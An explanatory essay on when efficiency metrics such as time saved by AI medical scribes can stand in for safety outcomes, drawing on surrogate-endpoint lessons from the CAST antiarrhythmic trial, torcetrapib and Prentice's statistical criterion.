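# When efficiency metrics stand in for safety outcomes in evaluations of AI assistance

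## What is a surrogate endpoint, and when does an efficiency metric become one?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that investigators use in place of the result they care about. Cardiologists want to know whether a drug prevents strokes, but counting strokes takes years, so they measure blood pressure after a few months and infer the drug's effect on strokes. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades and, after some bad failures, have developed tests for when to trust them. The same problem now arises with AI assistants, software that drafts notes, suggests diagnoses, writes code or answers questions. Many evaluations of these assistants report how much time they save, but many readers want to know whether they are safe.

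An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. The Hawaii Pacific Health Medical Group tried one with 79 clinicians from December 2024 to February 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) report that time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment among clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. If an administrator at another hospital concluded from this figure that the scribe was safe and ordered it for every clinic, the figure would not support her decision. Harvey and colleagues assessed safety separately by having clinicians rate 494 notes for accuracy and omissions. The clinicians thought the scribe was safe as long as someone reviewed each note before filing it. Their ratings are relevant to safety, but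 they are weak evidence because, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of self-auditing is prone to bias.

### Terms and notation

The *true outcome* is the result that people ultimately run an evaluation to learn about, such as death, injury or, for software, a security breach. A true outcome is a *safety outcome* if it consists of harm suffered or avoided. The statistician Ross Prentice called the true outcome a "true" endpoint when he proposed a formal definition of surrogacy in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), and regulators prefer "clinical outcome".

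An *efficiency metric* measures time, throughput or effort, such as minutes per note, patients per shift or code changes per week. A *process measure* records what workers did, not what happened to the people affected. One example is time to antibiotics, which a ward can log without knowing whether the patient recovered. The categories overlap, since minutes per note also describe what a worker did.

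The *treatment effect* is the average difference an intervention makes to a measurement, compared with not having it. The cleanest way to estimate it is a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who gets the intervention, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. The Hawaiian pilot compared the same clinicians before and after the intervention, without randomisation, so anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the season or the mix of patients, may have contributed to the 1.51 minutes.

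Three letters make the argument easier to follow. Z records whether someone has the assistant (Z = 1) or not (Z = 0), S is the surrogate, and T is the true outcome. With E for "average", a randomised trial estimates two treatment effects:

effect on S = E[S | Z = 1] − E[S | Z = 0]

effect on T = E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]

The surrogate question is whether somebody who knows only the effect on S may draw a conclusion about the effect on T.

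That depends on how the treatment (Z), the surrogate (S) and the true outcome (T) are connected. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, draw the possibilities as arrows. In the ideal case, arrows run from Z to S and from S to T, with no other route, so the treatment changes the true outcome only by changing the surrogate. Another diagram adds a direct arrow from Z to T. In a third case, Z affects both S and T, but S has no effect on T.

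On the path through S, the scribe might save the clinician minutes, leaving her less tired, so that she makes fewer mistakes and fewer patients come to harm. On the path that bypasses S, the scribe leaves out the chest pain that a patient mentioned, and the next doctor to read the note could miss a heart attack. Time in notes is the same whether or not the draft includes the chest pain. S can even look best where T is in danger, because checking a draft takes time, and a clinician who stops checking saves the most minutes and lets the most errors through.

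A correlation between S and T across clinicians is weak evidence that S can stand in for T because, as Buyse and colleagues explain, a background factor can drive both. Clinicians with simple cases presumably finish their notes quickly and also make few mistakes, but a faster way of writing notes would not simplify the cases of a colleague whose patients are complicated.

### How regulators grade surrogates

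According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a clinical outcome directly measures whether people feel or function better, or live longer, and a surrogate endpoint is a substitute that should predict such a benefit. The agency approved 45% of new drugs for sale on the basis of a surrogate between 2010 and 2012.

The FDA classifies surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them. A *candidate* surrogate is still being studied to see how well it predicts benefit. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale, from biology or from patterns of disease in populations, but too little clinical data. It can support accelerated approval, a programme that gets promising drugs to seriously ill patients sooner, but later data must show whether the prediction was right. A *validated* surrogate has both a clear mechanism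 and strong clinical evidence, and a company can win approval on it without a further study of the benefit itself. The statutory definition, given in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, separates markers "known to predict" clinical benefit from those "reasonably likely" to.

For the top grade, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), an entry in the joint glossary of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, requires in most cases several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the clinical outcome. Observational studies can lend support but generally cannot validate a surrogate on their own. Blood pressure has met this standard for stroke, as has haemoglobin A1c, a blood-sugar measure, for the small-vessel damage that diabetes causes. Validation also holds only for a defined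 context. As a warning, the Working Group cites a group of heart drugs that suppressed the extra beats that predict sudden death, but raised mortality.

A surrogate's grade does not always match the evidence for it. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a brief from a meeting of trial specialists in October 2025, gives two examples. Treatment effects on the rate of kidney function decline track effects on kidney failure very closely, yet the FDA accepts that surrogate only in select settings. Progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, is widely used, although its association with overall survival is often not strong. A measure's wide use in a field is therefore poor evidence that it is valid, and this applies to time saved, which AI evaluations customarily report.

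On this scale, minutes per note would be at best a candidate surrogate for patient safety, because little supports it beyond a plausible mechanism through fatigue.

Most of the surrogates above are biomarkers, which measure what is happening in a patient's body. Minutes per note is not a biomarker, so one might object to putting it on the scale at all. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that US regulators almost always mean a biomarker when they speak of a validated surrogate. But the term has been widening. *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023) extends it to "intermediate outcomes", which are measures of function or symptoms, such as exercise tolerance. These may already matter to the patient, but they also stand in for a later outcome, such as death.

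Ciani and colleagues found little agreement on which outcomes count as surrogates. At a consensus meeting, they showed 28 participants the main outcomes of six real trials and asked which were surrogates. For wound infection after surgery, 30% said it was a surrogate, 44% said it was not, and the rest were unsure. In a follow-up survey, patients and the experts who assess health technologies for payers tended to call intermediate outcomes surrogates, while clinicians and regulators tended not to, though some of these groups were small. Ciani and colleagues suggest considering how investigators measure the outcome, whether patients perceive it or benefit from it directly, what the trial set out to show, and how strongly the outcome is associated with the one of ultimate interest. On this view, weight loss can be the goal in a trial of obesity treatment and a surrogate in a trial about heart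 disease.

Time saved can likewise be an outcome or a surrogate, depending on the claim it supports. Doctors notice and benefit from a shorter evening at the keyboard, so in a study of their workload, the time saved is close to a true outcome. When someone cites the same time savings in an argument about patients, they are a surrogate. This use of the term is broader than that of Ciani and colleagues, who had in mind the health of trial participants, not the working day of staff. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) also extends the idea, applying the statistics of surrogate endpoints to offline evaluation, the testing of language-model systems away from live users.

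### Three uses of an efficiency figure

Sometimes the saved time is itself the benefit. Shand and Morris (2026), who are evaluating scribes for the English health service, point out in *Ambient voice technology in health care* that saving two minutes per consultation will not automatically create another appointment, and that the time may become breathing space, which can still be valuable. Similarly, *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods, notes that an improvement in an intermediate endpoint can be worthwhile for patients even if the course of the disease stays the same. A study is therefore not wrong to claim only that time was saved, whatever readers infer from it.

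An efficiency figure can also serve as evidence for safety if someone states a mechanism linking the two. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) gives the most plausible one: burnout and cognitive overload contribute to errors, so a scribe that relieves them may prevent some. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites research that associates burnout with more self-reported medical errors, but this correlation doesn't establish what happens to errors when a scribe reduces the workload. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes another mechanism, in which accurate notes lead to complete records and then to better clinical decisions. This mechanism depends on accuracy, so a time figure is no evidence for it.

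When a mechanism is stated, other people can check each step. Shand and Morris want evaluators to write the steps down in a logic model, a chart of inputs, staff activities, outputs and intended results. For the fatigue mechanism, the step to check is how clinicians use the time they save. When Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in London, led an evaluation of a scribe at nine health service sites, its economic model assumed that emergency clinicians could spend 80% of the time they saved on seeing additional patients. That assumption may be right, but clinicians can't use that same time to rest or recheck the note, so an advocate who counts it towards throughput cannot also count it towards safety.

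An efficiency metric can also become a surrogate when an evaluation reports minutes, workload and satisfaction but little about harm, and the reader takes the absence of bad news as evidence of safety. Nobody states this inference, which makes it hard to argue with. A reader could easily make it from the GOSH evaluation. The headline findings in GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concern time, workload, experience and throughput, including 8% shorter appointments and 13.4% more emergency patients per shift, and the summary concludes that the health service can "safely scale" technology. The hospital's announcement, GOSH (2025), also refers to "safely adopting AI" and describes plans for a rollout based on the trial. GOSH DRIVE, the hospital's innovation unit, lists the supplier's certifications and requires clinicians to review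 every note, which are reasons to expect safety. The 8% and 13.4% figures are not further evidence of safety, though a reader who sees them on the same page as the word "safely" may well think they are.

Studies in this literature often leave out harms. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 rapid review, found six studies of scribes in real use, and they seldom addressed safety. Ekstrom cautions that hospitals may have measured things they did not publish. The use of surrogate endpoints partly explains the gap. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) observe that trials with surrogate endpoints tend to be smaller and shorter, which is much of their appeal, but that small, short trials yield too little information on harms. Convenience also affects AI research. *The Patient/Industry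 Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how trials often choose metrics that are quick and easy to collect over outcomes that matter to patients, and how trials of medical AI seldom use those patient outcomes.

Manyara and colleagues recommend that authors of drug trials declare in the abstract that their main outcome is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces. The same rule would work for evaluations of AI assistance. Researchers studying a scribe would have to write "time in notes, as a surrogate for" a named outcome. If they see no need to name one, they are claiming only an efficiency gain.

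### From minutes to harm

Between time saved and patient injury lies a sequence of other things that can be measured. At each step, an evaluator has to either assume that one measure predicts the next or test whether it does.

| Rung | Example for an AI scribe | What must hold to reach the next rung |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved | Time in notes per appointment | The saved time reduces mistakes, and none of it comes from skipped checks |
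| Errors made | Omissions and inventions in the note, against a recording of the visit | Errors survive review, and somebody relies on them |
| Errors acted on | A doctor prescribes from a wrong drug list | No pharmacist, nurse or patient catches the mistake in time, and it does damage |
| Harm | Injury, death, an avoidable admission | Nothing: this is the safety outcome |

Most of the usual instruments measure things far removed from safety outcomes. *AI Scribes in Health Care* lists a workload questionnaire, burnout inventories and rating scales for note quality. Workload and burnout are as far from safety as time spent is. A quality score is closer to a measure of errors, but a well-organised note can still omit a drug allergy. The clinicians' ratings in Hawaii were about errors, but they measured them indirectly, since they recorded what busy people noticed in their own notes.

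An error count is still a surrogate, even though it sounds like a safety measure, because some errors are more likely than others to injure someone. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro ask whether an AI scribe's errors carry the same risk as a human's, since a person loses attention for a moment, whereas a scribe might confidently record a medication that nobody mentioned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians working alone make 100 errors per 1,000 notes and that 2% of these injure someone, which makes two injuries. If the scribe reduces the count to 60 errors, but they are more convincing and 5% of them injure someone, there are three injuries, a 50% increase despite 40% fewer errors.

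An error count is still a better surrogate for harm than a time measurement, because linking it to harm takes fewer assumptions. Using a surrogate for harm is acceptable in principle. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group names two that drug developers use: Hy's Law, a pattern in blood tests that predicts serious liver damage, and a lengthening of the heart's QTc interval, which predicts a dangerous heart rhythm. To justify using an error count in the same way, someone would have to show that changes to a scribe that lower the count also lower the number of people hurt.

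## How did drugs that corrected the measured problem come to kill patients?

The heart drugs in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's warning were antiarrhythmics, which steady the heart's rhythm. In the late 1980s, American doctors gave two of them, encainide and flecainide, to heart attack survivors to suppress extra heartbeats. The drugs did this very well, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared them with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

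### Why doctors treated extra heartbeats

A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and the electrical system that controls its rhythm. Afterwards the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, may contract before it has filled. These extra beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless somebody shocks the heart. Researchers also found a statistical link when they monitored 1,739 men with a past heart attack for an hour each and followed them for up to four years. Men with complex extra beats, such as two or more in a row, had three times the risk of sudden coronary death of men without them.

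This evidence showed that extra beats predicted death, but not that suppressing them would prevent it. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, a review of research on these beats, hospitals began monitoring and treating them in the late 1960s and continued for two decades without evidence that this helped.

Some experts had doubts. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction of the history. Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra beats set off sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress them. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference on whether approval should require evidence of fewer deaths or only of fewer extra beats. On Holman's account, companies paid for much of the agenda-setting,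 most speakers favoured accepting fewer extra beats as a surrogate for fewer deaths, and critics struggled to be heard. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit.

Holman tells this story to dispute a common reading of CAST. Another philosopher, Howick, uses the case to argue that a plausible mechanism is a poor guide to treatment. Holman replies that doctors relied on the mechanism only after companies had made a contested theory look settled. Both can be right, because an inference from a surrogate may already be weak, and it becomes more dangerous when the people who profit from it help choose the measurement.

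Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and, at the doctor's discretion, for milder ones that caused symptoms, but many doctors also prescribed them to patients without symptoms. In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989. He adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' potential to worsen arrhythmias.

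### What CAST found

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored CAST, describes its design in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder, and had few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, during a run-in period. Patients could enter the randomised comparison of the drugs with a placebo only if a drug reduced their extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 people who had started the run-in by March 1989, 1,727 (75%) had passed it and been randomised, according to the CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989).

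During the run-in, extra beats had decreased in every patient who went on to take encainide or flecainide, so a failure to improve the surrogate could not explain the results. If suppressing extra beats prevented sudden death, it should have done so in these patients.

In April 1989, the trial's safety board was surprised to find 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final totals after an average of ten months as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

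| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs raised the risk of death by 4.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took them over ten months. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, the cause of death that doctors had hoped to prevent.

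Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by then, so the investigators continued testing it alone in a sequel called CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the protocol to recruit people at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They also added a placebo group to the run-in. Without one, the first trial could not have shown whether a drug killed people in their first days of taking it. In CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during the first 14 days on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment.

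The investigators stopped that trial early too. In its longer phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the treatment was "not only ineffective but also harmful", though the evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks.

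### Why nobody noticed sooner

Before CAST, the drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that these data gave no indication of the danger, which CAST then found with about a quarter as many treated patients. They credit the trial's randomised, placebo-controlled design for the discovery. When a heart attack survivor dies suddenly, the disease seems the likely cause, and a doctor who has no untreated patients for comparison has little reason to suspect the drug.

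A doctor who trusted the surrogate might even have concluded that the drugs saved lives, because patients who responded to them lived longer than patients who did not, even though the drugs were killing some of the responders. A later analysis of both trials found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. They also had stronger hearts on average, but some of the gap remained after the analysts adjusted for this.

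Milder side effects gave no warning either. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on placebo as on the drugs.

One small trial had come close to finding the problem in 1980, as John Hampton, one of its investigators, recounted for the James Lind Library in 2015. His team thought about 100 patients would be enough to show a 25% fall in serious arrhythmias, so they gave lorcainide, a drug of the same class, to 48 heart attack patients and a placebo to 47. Arrhythmias did fall, but nine patients died on lorcainide and one on placebo. The team put this down to chance, partly because they had not specified death as an outcome in advance. Several journals rejected the paper, which was not published until 1993.

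Hampton says that nobody can know whether lorcainide caused those deaths, though he now thinks it likely. The trial, though large enough to test the drug's effect on the surrogate, was too small to test its effect on survival. Chalmers (2015) points out in *The true lorcainide story* that systematic reviews of earlier trials already suggested in the late 1980s that such drugs were likely to be lethal, but doctors kept using them.

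Estimates of the death toll differ widely. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States at the peak of the drugs' use. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested such claims against national records. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when the drugs arrived and no sharper fall when their sales dropped by 75% after CAST. They conclude that the records rule out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

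If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk that CAST measured, the drugs would have killed roughly 9,700 of them in ten months. But many users had other rhythm problems, and some presumably had healthier hearts. CAST is strong evidence about patients like those it studied but much weaker evidence about others, so its figure may not apply to these users. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes a similar point about current practice, arguing that doctors have stretched CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study.

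### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes four ways a treatment can improve a surrogate without a matching improvement in the true outcome.

**The surrogate is not on the causal path.** Something else causes both the surrogate and the true outcome, so changing the surrogate doesn't change the outcome. Extra heartbeats may be such a surrogate. A badly scarred heart could produce both the extra beats and the fatal rhythm, and a drug that suppresses the beats would not repair the scar. But this failure alone would only make a drug useless. Encainide and flecainide were lethal, so something else must also have gone wrong in CAST.

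**The treatment affects only one of several paths to the outcome.** The surrogate contributes to the true outcome, but so do other things that the treatment leaves alone. In osteoporosis, for example, fluoride increases bone density, but a bone's strength also depends on its structure. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* (Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues) describes a four-year trial in which 202 women took either sodium fluoride or a placebo, all with calcium. Fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%. Yet the women taking it had 163 new vertebral fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo, so fluoride apparently made some bones weaker. In the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone, even density fell, by 4%. A trial of this size could mislead, but *Fluoride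 for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), a review of the evidence, also reports denser spines without fewer vertebral fractures.

**A good treatment can look worthless if its benefit doesn't depend on the surrogate.** Around 1980, Hampton's team was studying beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, but lost interest when the drugs had little or no effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack. So the team switched to lorcainide, which probably killed people. Beta-blockers turned out to improve survival, and Maloney notes that this was apparently unrelated to any suppression of extra beats.

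**The treatment does harm by another route.** Even when the surrogate is on the causal path and the treatment improves it, the treatment can have another effect that outweighs the gain. Torcetrapib raises HDL, often called "good" cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, who all took a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher with torcetrapib, and the death rate was 58% higher.

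Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The investigators suspected that these unintended effects caused the harm, but they could not rule out that the drug's intended action was itself harmful. Two surrogates had improved while blood pressure worsened, so adding surrogates to a trial is most useful when some of them can detect harm.

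CAST probably also belongs under this last heading. The deaths are usually explained by the dangerous rhythms that antiarrhythmics can cause. But more patients also died of shock after a new heart attack on the drugs than on placebo (11 against 3), and the investigators said the mechanism was unknown. Doctors may show that a surrogate has failed long before anyone can explain why.

### Surrogates that worked

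Blood pressure is the best-known example of a successful surrogate outcome. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, cite it as a surrogate validated for trials of drugs that treat high blood pressure. Besides the mechanism and trial evidence that regulators ask for, they want researchers to understand all of a treatment's effects, including unintended ones.

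High blood pressure damages blood vessels, and trials have shown that drugs which lower it in different ways prevent strokes. Diuretics, for example, make the body shed salt and water, while calcium channel blockers relax the arteries. These drugs have little in common apart from lowering blood pressure, so it is reasonable to credit the lower pressure with much of the benefit.

The causal path is shorter still for HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. The virus causes AIDS by multiplying and destroying immune cells, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so the surrogate measures something very close to the disease process. Researchers nevertheless checked it against patient outcomes. In trials during the 1990s, larger and more lasting falls in viral load went with fewer cases of AIDS and fewer deaths, and the FDA came to accept it as a basis for approving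 HIV drugs. Viral load does not measure a drug's toxicity, so trials still have to record side effects.

Extra beats and HDL also had plausible mechanisms behind them, so plausibility alone does not separate the surrogates that worked from those that failed. The ones that worked also had trials that counted strokes, AIDS cases or deaths.

A surrogate can be valid in only a very narrow context. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class. For instance, the recurrence of colon cancer is a validated surrogate in trials of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, but that result does not automatically extend to a newer kind of drug. DeMets adds in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, that a surrogate may correlate with one clinical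 outcome and not with others. For example, a measure that predicts strokes well may not predict liver damage.

### From drugs to AI assistants

Each of the four failures has a counterpart in AI assistance. The examples below are invented.

| How the surrogate fails | What this could look like with an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| It is not on the causal path | Experienced programmers finish more code changes and also leave fewer security holes, but an assistant that raises a novice's output does not give her their experience. |
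| The treatment affects only one of several paths | A scribe makes doctors less tired, but most of the serious mistakes in their clinic come from lost test results. |
| The benefit bypasses the surrogate | A diagnostic assistant prompts a doctor to ask one more question, which lengthens the visit and uncovers a dangerous drug interaction. |
| The treatment does harm by another route | A chatbot answers a patient within seconds and wrongly persuades him that his chest pain can wait until Monday. |

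Evaluators of AI could also repeat the mistake of comparing responders with everyone else. The time savings at Hawaii Pacific Health, for instance, came from the scribe's heavier users, who may have differed from their colleagues to begin with.

The analogy with drugs is weakest in how harm reaches the patient. A drug acts directly on the body, and nobody can check and correct its effect on a heart cell beforehand. An assistant often acts through a person who can check its work. If a scribe's draft lists penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the clinician can delete the line before anyone acts on it. An assistant that makes many errors may therefore do little harm, and the death rates in CAST can't be used to estimate how dangerous a scribe is. This reassurance doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises patients directly, because the only person checking its advice may be the patient.

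How much a check protects patients depends on what the person checking can see. Doctors who prescribed encainide could see the extra beats disappear from the recordings, but they could not tell a death that the drug had caused from one that would have happened anyway. Some of an assistant's errors are easier to catch, such as a wrong drug name, which appears in the note. But if the scribe leaves out a symptom, only someone who remembers the patient mentioning it would notice.

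Checking also takes time, so clinicians who know that their hospital is measuring time may check less carefully. Measuring efficiency may therefore weaken the safeguard. Drugs do not have this problem. Encainide, for example, worked the same way whether or not anyone was counting heartbeats.

A software developer who learns of a dangerous error may be able to correct it for every user within days, which no drug company could do with encainide. But evidence about the software's safety can go out of date just as quickly. A surrogate validated for one drug may fail for another in the same class, and a link between time saved and patient safety might likewise not hold after a developer replaces the language model inside an AI scribe.

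CAST could also detect a lethal effect in 1,498 people because death was common among them. Even on placebo, 3.5% died within ten months. Serious injury from a single clinic visit is much rarer. If an assistant more than doubled that risk, as encainide and flecainide more than doubled the risk of death, a trial the size of CAST would probably miss the increase.

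## What must hold within a single trial for a surrogate to be valid?

The CAST investigators counted both extra heartbeats and deaths, so they could see that the surrogate had failed. When a trial records S and T for the same people, statisticians can also test whether S captures the treatment's effect on T, though they have disagreed since 1989 about exactly what to test. They use evidence pooled over many trials to answer a different question, whether effects on S predict effects on T.

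### The Prentice criterion

Investigators would like to test whether a treatment affects S and read the result as though they had tested T. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice makes this the definition of a surrogate: a test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on S must also be a valid test of the hypothesis that it has no effect on T. If P(S | Z) stands for how the values of S are distributed among people with treatment Z, the definition is

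P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

So the treatment changes the surrogate if it changes the true outcome, and only then.

One trial can't show this, because it gives only one result for S and one for T. Prentice therefore derived conditions that investigators can check using individual participants' records. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) present them as four conditions in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*.

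| Condition | In symbols | For an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | P(T \| Z) ≠ P(T) | Error rates differ with and without the scribe |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | P(S \| Z) ≠ P(S) | Note times differ with and without the scribe |
| The surrogate predicts the true outcome | P(T \| S) ≠ P(T) | Quick notes and slow notes have different error rates |
| The surrogate captures the whole effect | P(T \| S, Z) = P(T \| S) | Notes that took equally long have the same error rate with and without the scribe |

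The last row is the *Prentice criterion*. If it holds, then once you know how long a note took, also knowing whether the clinician used a scribe doesn't help you predict the chance of an error.

The overall rate of T is an average over the values of S:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

Under the criterion, the first factor on the right does not depend on Z. The treatment can then change T only by changing how often each value of S occurs, so a treatment with no effect on S has no effect on T.

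The criterion is hard to satisfy. Some of Prentice's colleagues wanted to judge breast-screening programmes by counting advanced cancers, which would be quicker than waiting for deaths. For the criterion to hold, women without an advanced cancer must have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they were in the programme, so "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The same must be true of women with an advanced cancer, so "advanced" can't include tumours that screening finds early enough to affect survival. A definition broad enough to meet the first condition may therefore be too broad to meet the second.

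Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, shows that the criterion alone guarantees only that a treatment which affects the true outcome T also affects the surrogate S. A treatment can still affect S without affecting T. For a scribe, this means that if note times stay the same, error rates do too. But hospitals buy scribes to change note times, and when those change, the criterion alone doesn't guarantee any change in error rates.

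Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the gap with artificial data. Their surrogate has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome, whether or not they are treated. The treatment moves many patients out of the middle level, some to the better level and some to the worse. The treatment therefore changes the surrogate, the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the Prentice criterion holds, yet 56% of patients have the outcome in both groups. This cannot happen if the surrogate has only two levels, such as quick and slow, so the four conditions are then enough.

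Prentice held that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared, and he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. In one large American trial, the intervention reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### A scribe that speeds up notes and adds errors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital randomises visits so that clinicians write some notes alone and others with an AI scribe. The surrogate, S, is whether the clinician finishes the note within five minutes. T is whether a harmful error remains in the signed note. Such an error is only a step towards injury, but we can treat it as the true outcome here.

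| Per 1,000 notes | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick notes | 400 | 700 |
| Errors in quick notes | 4 (1%) | 14 (2%) |
| Slow notes | 600 | 300 |
| Errors in slow notes | 18 (3%) | 12 (4%) |
| Errors in all notes | 22 (2.2%) | 26 (2.6%) |

Quick notes are safer than slow ones in both columns. An analyst who had error rates only for the notes written without AI would probably expect the scribe to help. If 70% of notes become quick and the old error rates still apply, the overall rate should be

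0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 3% = 1.6%

which is well below 2.2%. The actual rate rises to 2.6%. Having more quick notes lowers the forecast by 0.6 percentage points, but notes written with the scribe have an error rate one point higher than notes of the same speed written without it, so the net change is an increase of 0.4 points. The Prentice criterion fails, and the table shows this directly: quick notes have error rates of 1% and 2%, and slow notes 3% and 4%.

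A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) call this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives antiarrhythmic drugs as a real example.

The hospital could easily miss the harm. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 40 notes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain in speed. Somebody would have to check about 23,000 notes in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise in errors.

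### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

To confirm the Prentice criterion, investigators would have to show that the treatment has no effect on T among people with the same S. A statistical test can reject this claim but cannot prove it, because a small trial may simply have missed the effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

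proportion explained = 1 − (effect on T after adjusting for S) / (effect on T)

Adjusting for S means comparing treated and untreated people who have the same value of S. The proportion is 1 if the difference in their outcomes disappears and 0 if adjusting doesn't change that difference.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial in which 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a drug that lowers it, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Of the men on the drug, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. They measured the drug's effect as a difference in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of having such an event. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol levels at one year shrank the effect from −0.261 to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit.

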